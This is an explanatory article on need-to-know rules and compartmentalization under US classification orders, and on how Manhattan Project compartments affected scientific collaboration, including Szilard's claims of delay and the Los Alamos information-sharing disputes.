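# Need-to-know compartmentalization and its costs to scientific collaboration

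## What are need-to-know and compartments?

Need-to-know is the rule that people with a security clearance get only the information their assigned task requires. Compartmentalization applies this rule to a whole project. Managers divide the project's knowledge into compartments, each with its own access list, so that few people see more than one. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and military and intelligence agencies still work this way. Scientists have complained about it since the 1940s because research depends on people telling each other what they have found. AI companies that let an outside researcher use a restricted model face a related choice between allowing general use and limiting use to one approved project.

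### Level, clearance and need-to-know

In the United States, these rules come almost entirely from presidential orders. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (Lauren Harper, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). The central text is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. It distinguishes three things that people often confuse.

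An official with the authority to classify assigns a level to a piece of information based on how much its disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security. The information is Confidential if the expected harm is damage, Secret if it is serious damage, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage. An official in real doubt between two levels must choose the lower.

A clearance is an official finding, usually made after a background investigation, that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level.

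Under the 2009 order, need-to-know is a finding that a person "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out, or help with, a lawful and authorized government function. Because it depends on the person's task, it can end when the task does, even if the person's clearance and the document's classification level stay the same.

To see classified information, a person must have been found eligible, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't give access to any document. One practical reason is the volume of classified material. Harper reports that in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies counted 58,501 new decisions to classify something and 49 million decisions to carry an existing classification over into new material. If a clearance were enough, everyone who held one could browse all of the material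 at or below their level.

Need-to-know is confused with clearance partly because a clearance also begins with a need. An earlier order, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), defines the two needs separately. "Need for access" means that an employee's work requires information at a particular level, and "need-to-know" means that the work requires a particular item. An engineer who will handle Secret drawings has a need for access at the Secret level, so her employer can put her forward for a clearance. Whether she may see the drawings for a different machine is decided separately each time.

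Access does not always require both a clearance and a need to know. Under the 2009 order, an agency can waive need-to-know for historians and former presidents, even though they have no current task that requires the documents. People who need some less sensitive information from foreign governments may see it without a clearance.

### One request for a report

Suppose a metallurgist with a Top Secret clearance works on reactor fuel and hears that another project has written a Secret report on corrosion in a similar alloy. Her clearance is higher than the report requires, and she has signed her nondisclosure agreement. She asks an acquaintance on the other project for a copy.

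The person who holds a classified report ordinarily decides whether someone else needs to know what is in it. The 1995 order defines need-to-know as a determination "made by an authorized holder of classified information". The 2009 wording is looser, placing the decision "within the executive branch", and agencies settle the details in their own directives. The holder must judge whether the requester's task requires the information, regardless of the requester's rank or reputation. On a strict reading, the chance that the report might turn out to be useful is also irrelevant.

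If someone with clearance is writing the specification for a fuel casing and asks for a report that contains the corrosion rates for the alloy she has to use, the holder should grant the request. The 2009 order also requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions, so a holder who refuses such a request out of habit is misapplying the rule.

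He may still have good reason to refuse. Her project may use a different alloy, in which case she is curious about the report but doesn't need it for her work. She may need only one table, in which case he should give her that table and withhold the rest. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the project's regulations explicitly required that a worker need the information for his job and receive only as much as the job required. The report may also have come from another agency, which marked it as not to be shared without permission. Or it may be in a compartment, in which case he has no authority to share it, however good her reasons.

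A compartment replaces his private judgment with a list and a procedure for joining it. Someone in authority formally admits, or "reads in," each person who joins, usually after a briefing and a signed agreement. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out the procedure for special access programs, which are US government programs with access limits and safeguards beyond those normal for their classification level. Someone already inside the program has to nominate the metallurgist and explain in writing why she needs access. Officials then check her clearance and a recent questionnaire about her, and judge whether the need is real, before an approving official decides. If approved, she signs the agreement and then gets a briefing on what the program is protecting and how to protect it.

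That official can turn her down for lack of a need-to-know even if her record is spotless. Some programs also cap the number of places. The person who nominated her may try again but must add further justification. Security staff end people's access, or "debrief" them, when their work no longer requires it, and normally when they are posted elsewhere for more than 180 days without a continuing need.

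During the war, laboratories sometimes settled such requests in advance. In June 1943 General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, met the heads of its Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories to agree on what information the two sites could share. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the agreement named the people at each site who could exchange information and covered only data that would benefit the work at both. This was a stricter test than the metallurgist faces, because a report that would have helped only Los Alamos would have failed it, at least on paper.

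All these procedures share a weakness that matters a good deal for research. A researcher must show that she needs a report she has not read to someone who may know little about her work, and she cannot ask for a report she has never heard of.

### What a compartment is meant to achieve

The simplest purpose of compartments is to limit how much any one person can reveal. A spy, an employee who leaks to a newspaper, and one who talks too freely on a train can each reveal only what they know. Careless people matter at least as much as disloyal ones. When the Manhattan Project's counterintelligence officers traced leaks of classified information, they found that carelessness or ignorance had caused most of them. Background investigations are poor at detecting carelessness because they mainly look for reasons to doubt someone's loyalty or reliability. Compartments limit the damage from a leak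 without anyone having to predict who will be responsible for it.

The other purpose is to hide how the parts fit together. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. For this reason, under the 2009 order, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the items do not reveal individually. Manhattan Project managers applied the same principle when they broke up the blueprints of the production plants, so that a person with one sheet would learn as little as possible about the whole. They also had plants split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that a supplier could fill an order without being able to guess what it was for.

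The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon’s Ecosystem Of Secrecy* describes present-day special access programs with several compartments under one "umbrella", where people in one compartment may not know that the work in another exists. The article adds that two companies from the same industry may be working on different parts of a program, and compartments keep each from learning the other's trade secrets. Intelligence agencies also use sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly covers sources and methods. A special access program can hold information of any classification level, but access to it is more tightly controlled. Neither label is a fourth level above Top Secret.

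### What compartments might cost

The National Counterintelligence Center judges that compartmentalization probably drew more criticism than any other part of the Manhattan Project's security system. Critics say it keeps people from sharing information that would have helped. They also say errors survive longer, because fewer people see a piece of work and those who do may lack the knowledge to find the fault. Their third charge is that research slows down, because people wait for permission or repeat work that another group has already done. Separating two groups reduces communication almost by definition. The other two harms are less certain, because they depend on whether the missing conversations would have changed anything.

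Compartments limit what one insider can expose, but they also limit who can talk to whom. Sixty people who may all talk to each other form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. If they are divided into six closed groups of ten, each group has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so 270 remain, about 15%. If the project's knowledge is spread evenly over the groups, and each person knows what their own group knows, a single insider can expose a sixth of it instead of all of it. But the division also removes 1,500 pairs. A chemist in one group and an engineer in another, for example, would lose the chance to find out from each other that the same faulty gauge was spoiling both their measurements.

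The same sum for other divisions looks like this:

| Closed groups | People in each | Pairs who may talk | Share of all pairs | Share of knowledge one insider can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,770 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 870 | 49% | 50% |
| 3 | 20 | 570 | 32% | 33% |
| 6 | 10 | 270 | 15% | 17% |
| 12 | 5 | 120 | 7% | 8% |

The last two columns fall at nearly the same rate. In a group of ten, each person can talk to 9 of the 59 others and can expose what 10 of the 60 people know, and these fractions are nearly equal whatever the size of the group. So if every pair and every secret were worth the same, dividing people into groups would reduce the possible conversations by about the same share as the possible loss, however many groups there were.

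Giving one person in the first group access to the second restores ten of the lost pairs. The most that one insider could expose doubles, from a sixth to a third, but only that person could expose that much. Averaged over all sixty people, the exposure rises only from 16.7% to 16.9%. Real projects always have some people with access to two compartments and a few with access to many, so the worst case is worse than the table suggests.

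The larger omission is that some pairs matter more than others. Most of the 1,770 have nothing useful to say to each other about the work. Suppose only 40 pairs have something useful to discuss. If managers assigned people to the six groups at random, about 6 of those 40 pairs would end up in the same group. If managers grouped people who depend on each other's results, 35 might. The table and the protection against a single insider would be the same in both cases, but random assignment would lose about 34 useful pairs, while grouping by work would lose 5. The cost therefore depends much more on who is grouped together than on the number of groups.

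Compartment boundaries are hard to draw well for two reasons. First, managers have to draw them before the research is done, when nobody can be sure which results will bear on which problem. The useful connections they miss are likely to be the unexpected ones. Second, compartments serve different purposes that call for different boundaries. A security officer who only wants to limit what one person can give away can follow the existing divisions in the work, and may lose little by doing so. If he also wants to hide what the parts add up to, he has to separate closely related parts, where scientists have the most reason to talk to each other.

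## How did the Manhattan Project divide up its knowledge?

The managers of the Manhattan Project divided knowledge in two ways. In the factories, they separated closely related pieces of work so that few people could tell what they were making. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, they restricted contact with outsiders but let most of the scientists talk to each other, because they depended on each other's results. It was harder to settle how much information laboratories could share, and Groves and the scientists argued about it through much of 1943.

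### From voluntary silence to Army rules

Physicists began keeping secrets before the government required it. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, the splitting of nuclei that makes a bomb possible. The Americans refused at first. In April 1940, with Europe at war, the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most of them to hold back sensitive papers, according to the National Counterintelligence Center.

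Formal compartments followed within months. In June 1940 the government's uranium committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee, a new civilian body that modeled its security rules on those of the Army and Navy because it expected to work mainly for them. Its subcommittees had to compartmentalize information strictly, classify sensitive material and obtain clearances for all their employees. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, also a civilian agency, took over the uranium work in November 1941 and kept much the same system. Some scientists later blamed the Army for the compartments that these civilian agencies had introduced.

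In March 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran that office, to go ahead with a program to build the bomb, and asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat this as a mandate for unprecedented secrecy, covering even the fact that a secret project existed. Bush and his colleagues handed the program over to the Army that year, partly because they thought it was best prepared to enforce secrecy in wartime. The Army ran the program through a new engineering command, the Manhattan District.

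The civilian office had applied compartmentalization mostly to research organizations. The Army's main change was to extend it to almost everything, including construction, purchasing and factory work, as the program grew from a set of university contracts into an industry with tens of thousands of workers.

The District's two basic rules limited each worker to the information his job required. Under its regulations, managers also had to organize employees into small teams as far as possible. Each team worked on its own phase of a job, and its members could not inspect other teams' work or discuss it with them. This ban went further than the two basic rules because it restricted ordinary conversation between people who might work in the same building.

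The District also broke up the plant blueprints, divided the orders for raw materials, and told commercial firms not to manufacture and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Security officers gave code names to sites, materials and the better-known scientists. Los Alamos became Site Y, plutonium became 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton appeared in correspondence as A. H. Comas.

Most workers knew only about activity at their own site, and generally did not know exactly what their building produced. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the form of uranium needed for a bomb, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Because employees did not know what the secret was, security instructors could not explain why it mattered, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

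### Groves's rule

Groves later summed up the policy by saying that each worker should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Read literally, the rule forbade managers from withholding what a worker needed as much as from telling him too much. Nearly all the complaints from scientists were about not being told what they needed to know.

Groves also claimed that the need-to-know rule "greatly improved overall efficiency" because it made people "stick to their knitting". He thought it reminded everyone that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy scientists' curiosity. The history *The Manhattan Project* likewise describes Groves as wanting the scientists to spend all their time on the bomb and resist lines of research with no direct use for it.

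Groves's claim is easier to believe of the factories than of the laboratories. Someone who runs a machine by a fixed procedure may lose little by not knowing what the next building makes. An instruction to know "nothing else" is much riskier for a researcher, who can't foresee which facts will matter. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves understood the scientists' contribution as crucial but as only one of many components the project needed. Groves was also judging from the one project he ran, with no openly run bomb project for comparison. The physicist Leo Szilard, who worked in Chicago, made the opposite charge, that compartments had delayed the project by many months.

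Groves applied the need-to-know policy to the executive branch, military officers and members of Congress, none of whom could claim access just because of their position. But by early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and they doubted they could get it without telling somebody in Congress what it was for. So in February the Secretary of War, the Army chief of staff and Bush briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June officials briefed four senators. Most other members accepted their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and necessary.

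### What one laboratory could tell another

By 1943 several laboratories were working on parts of the same problem. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which Compton headed, was developing the reactors that would make plutonium. Los Alamos, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, had to work out how to make a bomb from plutonium or uranium. Project leaders all accepted some limits on what the laboratories could tell each other, but the civilians wanted looser limits than the Army did. In December 1942 Compton suggested increasing the number of responsible people exempt from compartmentalization.

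The Army preferred written agreements that detailed what two sites could exchange and how. For anything an agreement did not cover, scientists needed special permission from the District's chief engineer or from Groves, so an unexpected question could be held up because Groves was busy. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), Groves was the only person who knew about the entire project, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

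Edward Condon, the deputy director of Los Alamos, resigned over this arrangement on 26 April 1943, after about a month there. He was a physicist who had directed research at Westinghouse. The historian Robert Seidel writes in *Here's your damned organization chart* that Condon thought the security rules would prevent effective contact with the parts of the project that Los Alamos had to coordinate with. In his letter, Condon compared the policy to attempting a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". He added that it depressed him so much that he would be more useful to the war effort at Westinghouse.

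An encyclopedia article, *Edward Condon*, traces the quarrel to Groves's objection to Oppenheimer discussing the work with Compton in Chicago. If so, Groves was objecting to a conversation between the heads of two laboratories that depended on each other. The minutes of the Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the project, mention Condon's "alleged reasons" for leaving, which suggests some doubt about them. Condon had also never fully decided to stay. His resignation is good evidence of how an experienced research manager reacted to the rules, but he left too early to see how they would work.

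Less than two months later, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos. The basic test was whether the information would benefit the work at both places. Scientists could exchange findings on the chemistry and metallurgy of the bomb materials and on some of their nuclear properties. They could also discuss when Los Alamos would need and could get small amounts of uranium and plutonium for experiments. They could not discuss the design or operation of the production piles, the design of weapons, or the schedule for producing material in bulk.

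The excluded subjects seem to have been chosen to hide the bomb schedule. Someone who knew both how fast the piles would produce plutonium and how much one bomb required could work out roughly when the first bomb would be ready and how often others could follow. The agreement kept knowledge of the production rate mostly at one site and knowledge of the amount per bomb mostly at the other. Three people at Los Alamos were to receive estimates of when large amounts of plutonium would arrive, because someone there had to plan for the deliveries.

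The scientists named in the agreement could exchange information through formal reports, secret letters, or visits and conferences. For the most sensitive matters, or when there was serious doubt that an exchange was proper, Oppenheimer or a specially designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. A Los Alamos chemist could get a method for measuring impurities in plutonium through the named contacts, but the agreement did not cover questions about when the first few kilograms would arrive.

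The three men nevertheless said the agreement's main purpose was to keep the exchange of information as rapid and effective as possible. Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, warned that the proposed rules might later need to be loosened. Within weeks, both Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller worried that Los Alamos had too few channels to the other sites.

Getting information from Oak Ridge was particularly difficult. The physicist John Manley wanted Los Alamos to have a regular liaison there, but Groves asked him for a list of questions first. In a letter that Los Alamos National Laboratory printed in 1983, Manley sent the list and told Groves, "The list is not exhausted—I am." He pointed out that nobody could think of all the relevant questions in advance. For example, the laboratory could not sensibly divide a small amount of plutonium among its experiments without knowing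 when more would come and how much. It also could not specify how much polonium it needed for one application without knowing how polonium and plutonium production compared, mainly in time.

Manley also wrote that he could not understand why Groves felt a liaison would compete with him. His letter is one side of an argument, but its two examples are specific and hard to dismiss as curiosity. Both concerned choices that Los Alamos had to make, so by Groves's own rule the laboratory needed the information. In November 1943 Oppenheimer finally got permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants.

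### Inside the fence at Los Alamos

Groves at first wanted the Los Alamos scientists to serve as officers under military discipline, but many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected strongly. In *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), which confirmed Oppenheimer's duties as director, Groves and Bush's deputy, James Conant, settled for civilian staff during the first stage of the work, with commissions to follow no earlier than January 1944. The Army never carried out the second step. The letter also made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilians and their families, which gave him room to write his own rules.

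Oppenheimer saw secrecy as more than a nuisance imposed by the Army. At a planning meeting on 6 March 1943, he said that if the scientists "muff it, we will get clamped down on" so hard that many would leave. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the bargain he accepted, in which the scientists would communicate freely inside the laboratory and live with tight controls on everything that left it. For over a year, residents could leave the immediate area only on laboratory business or in an emergency, and from December 1943 censors read their personal mail.

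He set out the internal rules in a memorandum of 21 June 1943, "Dissemination of Information". Wellerstein calls it an attempt at a middle ground between Groves's compartments and the total exchange that most of the scientists wanted. A person could see written material if it would help him work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. This was a far looser test than Groves's. The metallurgist who wanted the report on a similar alloy would only have had to show that it would be useful, not that she couldn't do her job without it.

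Scientists who knew the work judged such requests. Los Alamos had divisions for theory, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and ordnance, each made up of smaller groups. A group leader could give someone access to a particular piece of information. A division leader could give any properly cleared person general access by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of who could see all or part of each secret document. Oppenheimer urged everyone to think before speaking but did not otherwise regulate conversation.

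The weekly colloquium departed even further from Groves's policy. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, suggested a regular technical meeting, and in May 1943 the laboratory's governing board put Teller in charge of it. Regular attendees would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress, which compartmentalization was supposed to prevent. Groves called the colloquium a major security hazard and complained that people were discussing too much of the overall project.

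Oppenheimer answered that the colloquium was good for morale. Seidel reports that he also argued it could improve security, because people who understood the work would see why they had to keep it secret. For the same reason, his memorandum let people read a document if it would help them keep secrets. The argument had some merit, since carelessness and ignorance caused most of the project's leaks. But it did not address deliberate spying, and two of the laboratory's scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were passing information to the Soviet Union.

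Groves and Oppenheimer compromised over the Los Alamos colloquium. It was open to staff members with scientific degrees or equivalent training, who wore white badges, but not to technicians or other employees. Groves also barred any discussion of production schedules or of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although the Department of Energy notes that such information was vital to Los Alamos. Speakers sometimes left out figures of military value.

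The compromise allowed the scientific staff as a group to share information but excluded technicians. A technician might work with an instrument all day and know its faults better than anyone at the colloquium, but he couldn't attend because of his job title. The compromise was based on the assumption that useful ideas would come from people with scientific training.

### The British complaint

British scientists were also working on an atomic bomb, and in some respects they were ahead. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer's group, then at Berkeley, read British reports that analyzed the bomb's mechanism in somewhat more depth than American work had. But the exchange was already incomplete. When Oppenheimer wrote to the British physicist Rudolf Peierls that November to compare calculations, he could not mention the idea of a bomb fueled by deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

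British officials and scientists who came to the United States in late 1942 were surprised that Groves planned still more compartments, since many of them thought the existing ones already made efficient work impossible. They soon had a more serious complaint, that the Americans were using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them. The National Counterintelligence Center, an American security agency, also calls the policy a convenient excuse in its own account.

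American leaders treated the question of how much to tell an ally as a political one. In *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked for presidential instructions on exchanges with the British and raised the issue of the bomb's place in postwar international relations. A scientist who asked a question and was told he had no need to know the answer could not tell whether the refusal was based on his task or on a policy toward his country.

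The dispute lasted many months, until Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill settled it in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. The first British scientists reached Los Alamos that December, and their colleagues eventually worked in nearly all of its divisions. The British complaint is hard to reject, because Groves's organization quickly found that these scientists had a need to know once the two governments had agreed, even though their physics was no more relevant to the bomb than before.

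## Did compartments delay the atomic bomb?

Compartments probably delayed the bomb project, but by less than the eighteen months that Szilard claimed before Congress. The idea he said compartments had blocked reached American officials about nine months late, and compartments were only one of the reasons. His other examples involve smaller losses, and in several of them bad decisions, politics or lack of money did more harm than secrecy.

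Szilard made his most detailed complaint in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), which set out over some forty pages what had gone wrong since 1939. He wrote before anyone knew whether the production plants would work, so hindsight did not shape his account. But he also had personal grievances, because officials had kept him off committees for being foreign-born and had refused to support his reactor design.

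### The calculation nobody did at Columbia

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the lighter form, or isotope, that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1940, Szilard and the physicist Enrico Fermi were studying fission in one group at Columbia University in New York, while the chemist Harold Urey was studying ways to separate the isotopes in another. The fission group could estimate how much pure uranium-235 would explode, but only the separation group could judge whether anyone could produce that much.

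According to Szilard, officials stopped free exchange between the groups in autumn 1940. Columbia's contracts that November barred him and Fermi from learning about the centrifuge, a spinning machine for separating isotopes that Urey was developing with Navy money. Szilard had discussed that method with Urey earlier in the year. He was so discouraged that he never wrote up measurements from 1939 that showed how readily uranium-235 splits. Szilard was certain they would have done the "simple calculations" for a small bomb if Urey had known the result and he himself had known that separation would get proper funding.

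In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235 if nothing slowed the neutrons that fission releases. American physicists had mostly studied slow neutrons, which suit a reactor. In a bomb, a slow-neutron reaction would blow the metal apart before much of the uranium had fissioned. Frisch and Peierls found that fast neutrons could sustain an explosive reaction in about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their figure was too low, but it meant that an aircraft could carry a bomb.

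The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to investigate whether an atomic bomb was possible. By July 1941 the committee had drafted a report that estimated a bomb would need ten kilograms of uranium-235 and could be ready in about two years. The draft also recommended a method of separating the uranium. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the report turned the American effort around. Only two months earlier, an American review under Compton had discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons and expected none before 1945.

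Szilard was right that the Americans had missed the idea and that the British supplied it, but it is less clear that compartments were the reason. Frisch and Peierls did their calculation at least six months before the split at Columbia, when Szilard, Fermi and Urey could still talk freely to each other. All three attended a meeting in Washington on 15 June 1940, according to the official history of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Between them they held both halves of the idea, but they were thinking about something else. The group recommended spending about $140,000 on measurements and on an experiment with uranium and carbon, which was a step toward a reactor.

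The compartments removed later chances to put the halves together, a real loss but a smaller one than Szilard described. There were other barriers too. Americans had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, but Szilard complained that Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, did not pass on important information even to the committee's own members.

### Where eighteen months could come from

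Szilard told a Senate committee on 10 December 1945 that the project had failed to put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment", as the National Counterintelligence Center quotes him. Leviero, in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, reported Szilard's claim that if the Americans had reached the British conclusions in the autumn of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944. When a senator asked how long the delay had been, Szilard's "best guess" was that a bomb could have been ready in about the spring of 1944. The first test was in July 1945, so his guess implies a delay of about fifteen months.

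The delay can also be counted forward from the autumn of 1940, when he said the idea should have come:

| Event | Date | Months after October 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant receive the draft MAUD report | July 1941 | 9 |
| Bush takes the British findings to Roosevelt | October 1941 | 12 |
| Officials decide to enlarge the program | December 1941 | 14 |
| The program has a clear goal and plenty of money | Spring 1942 | about 18 |

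Only the last row gives eighteen months, and that includes the nine months or so American officials took to act on the idea once they had it. They would have needed time to act in 1940 too, and probably more, because the United States was not yet at war. Compartments at Columbia can therefore account for nine months of the delay at most.

Money was short throughout this period. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 in total for uranium projects, while one radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Szilard listed poor funding between October 1939 and December 1941 as a separate cause of delay, so his two complaints cover many of the same months. But the complaints are connected. Bush held back partly because nobody had shown him that uranium research would be useful during the war, and a convincing calculation for a small bomb might have released the money sooner.

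The separation of information helped Bush in one respect. The American scientists who reviewed the program again in the autumn of 1941 did not see the British report, so he got two independent assessments. The Americans were more cautious, estimating that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but they agreed that it was feasible.

### The losses in Szilard's list

The 1944 memo's most convincing example is uranium metal, which the Chicago laboratory needed for the first reactor. Manufacturers had tried and failed to make it in quantity with calcium. Urey's project had uranium tetrafluoride, a compound that magnesium can turn into metal, available in 1941, but nobody told Szilard. He could not act on the idea of using magnesium until the middle of 1942, when he persuaded a small company to try it, and the first few experiments worked. A college professor named Spedding then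 turned his laboratory into a factory and was soon producing two tons of metal a day.

We know what fact Szilard lacked, what he would have done with it, and that it would have worked. People were also waiting for the result, since the Chicago reactor started up on 2 December 1942, within two days of the pure materials becoming available. If the builders had received the metal earlier, they might well have started the reactor earlier, though they also needed pure graphite and uranium oxide.

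The bomb would not necessarily have come sooner by the same amount. The scientists' work was only one of the components Goldberg describes, and a delay to one component delays the bomb only if the others have to wait for it. An earlier reactor in Chicago would have given engineers useful experience, but they would still have had to design and build the huge reactors that produced plutonium for bombs.

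The same test weakens another of Szilard's examples. In January 1942 officials told him to stop talking to Teller, who had no clearance. Szilard blamed this for a six-month delay in realizing how thoroughly chemists would have to purify plutonium. But the chemists probably had time to catch up, because the project had no large quantity of plutonium to purify until Hanford, the production site in Washington State, began operating in late 1944.

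Szilard also thought that secrecy had held back the centrifuge. Engineers at Westinghouse who understood its importance were not free to explain it to colleagues whose support they needed. But the machine also had serious technical problems, and the project would have needed tens of thousands of centrifuges. Szilard admitted that he and his colleagues didn't know enough to be sure. Centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium only decades later.

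Much of the delay described in the memo had little to do with access to information. The War Department chose an engineering firm that Chicago scientists thought incapable of the job, and took four months to come around to their view. A committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee, which by Szilard's count delayed the work another five months. In both cases the scientists had discussed the decision freely among themselves and were nearly unanimous, but nobody with authority had to listen to them.

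Szilard thought compartmentalization made it easier for officials to ignore scientists' advice. Scientists from different projects could not agree on joint recommendations while they were barred from discussing each other's work, and one laboratory was easier to ignore than all of them. This is plausible for choices between competing methods, such as how to divide money between reactors and isotope separation. It doesn't explain why officials overruled Chicago about an engineering firm for its own reactors.

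### The question-answer game

Szilard also complained about the kind of advice scientists give when they see only part of a problem. The chemical company du Pont was building the Hanford reactors from a design by the physicist Eugene Wigner and his group in Chicago. Du Pont's engineers consulted the Chicago laboratory mostly by sending it questions, which people there called the "question-answer game".

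Szilard's example was the distance between reactors. If du Pont asked only what distance would be safe, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions they could and recommend ten miles. The question did not mention labor or materials, so they had no reason to accept any risk to save them. Spreading the reactors out used up both, and by Szilard's figures the site already needed 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railroad. If someone had asked for a reasonable compromise between safety, materials and time, he wrote, the answer would have been very different.

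This could happen without either side making a mistake. The scientists gave a true answer to the question they got, and du Pont could truthfully say that it was following their recommendation. Similarly, the metallurgist may get the one table she requests from the holder of a report and not learn that another table would have changed her design.

A narrow question can also contain an unfounded assumption. In 1941 officials asked a panel that included Szilard whether the spontaneous fission of uranium-235, in which nuclei split without being hit by a neutron, would make a bomb hard to set off. Szilard pointed out that nobody had grounds for attributing the spontaneous fission to uranium-235 rather than uranium-238, and he asked the panel to say so in its reply. He never saw the final text and wrote that he therefore did not know what he had "recommended".

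As a remedy, Szilard proposed that the two staffs work together. Chicago offered to send Fermi to du Pont's headquarters in Delaware, and then Wigner with his whole group, but the company declined both offers. The laboratory received the blueprints, but its scientists said they could not tell from them whether the reactors would work, because the drawings did not contain all the information they needed. Szilard argued that it is impossible to pass on knowledge "in the form of a well-wrapped package".

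Any two organizations that keep their staffs apart can end up playing the game, so secrecy was not its only cause. But need-to-know makes the game harder to avoid, because an official who may release only what a task requires has to know exactly what the other person wants. That is why Groves wanted a list of questions from Manley. Nobody can say how many weeks of delay the spacing of the reactors caused. The ten-mile figure is Szilard's own, and cautious engineers might have wanted a wide gap between untried reactors regardless of what they asked Chicago.

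### The Navy's thermal diffusion plant

For more than a year, the Manhattan Project also ignored liquid thermal diffusion, a working method of enriching uranium. The physicist Philip Abelson had developed it for the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, which wanted nuclear power for submarines. His apparatus consisted of tall columns, each made of three nested pipes. Steam heated the innermost pipe, water cooled the outside of the middle pipe, and a liquid uranium compound filled the narrow gap between them. The lighter isotope tended to collect near the hot wall, and the rising liquid carried it to the top. The apparatus was simple and cheap to build, but it used a lot of steam and enriched the uranium only slightly.

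Groves knew about the method by December 1942, when he visited the Navy's laboratory. He judged the research competent but "extremely limited" and decided that the process needed too much steam (Ahern 2003). He was not up to date on the Navy's progress when Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944 to suggest another look (*The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Department of Energy Office of Scientific and Technical Information).

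In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Philip Abelson’s Interview (2002)*, Abelson recalls how the news had reached Los Alamos. He was told to be in the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight one evening with a summary of his results, and there he met William Parsons, a Navy captain who worked at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer, who had also been reading two-year-old reports on Abelson's work, saw that the columns could be useful without producing bomb-grade uranium. They could enrich uranium slightly and feed it to the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which would then produce more and purer material.

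Groves acted quickly on the suggestion. A review committee visited Abelson's new plant in Philadelphia in June 1944, construction workers broke ground at Oak Ridge on 6 July, and the first columns were ready by 15 September. The Oak Ridge plant, called S-50, had 2,142 columns, compared with 100 at Abelson's plant.

Compartments explain only part of the earlier neglect. Roosevelt had ordered that the Army run the bomb program and that the Navy stay out. Bush had recommended this, and he had been quarreling with the admiral who supported the Navy's research. The order excluded Abelson because he worked for the Navy, regardless of what information his task required. The services also competed for supplies. In October 1943 Groves refused to give the Navy more of the uranium compound, although Abelson had invented a practical way to make it and shared the method freely.

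There were also good technical reasons to doubt the Navy's method. An expert review in early 1943 recommended expanding the Navy's work but not using it to replace gaseous diffusion, the method used at the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge. Scientists had a better theoretical understanding of gaseous diffusion, in which a uranium gas passes through a long series of porous barriers. Ahern concludes that the Army sidelined the Navy mainly because it wanted a bomb as soon as possible and feared losing people and materials to a submarine project.

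Compartments kept apart the people who might have seen how the methods could be combined. Abelson had almost no contact with anyone at the electromagnetic or gaseous diffusion plants. Reviewers compared his process with theirs as a rival way to make the same product, and by that standard it did poorly. Oppenheimer judged it by whether it could supply the raw material the electromagnetic plant needed. He could do this because he knew about both and because a naval officer on his staff was willing to arrange a meeting in a theater.

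Estimates of the delay vary widely, and nearly all come from people who took part. Manhattan Project officials credited S-50 with shortening the war by at least eight days. Ross Gunn, who directed the Navy's program, said it raised the national production of uranium for the bomb by 20%, but also accused the Army of having "prolonged the war by many months" by obstructing him.

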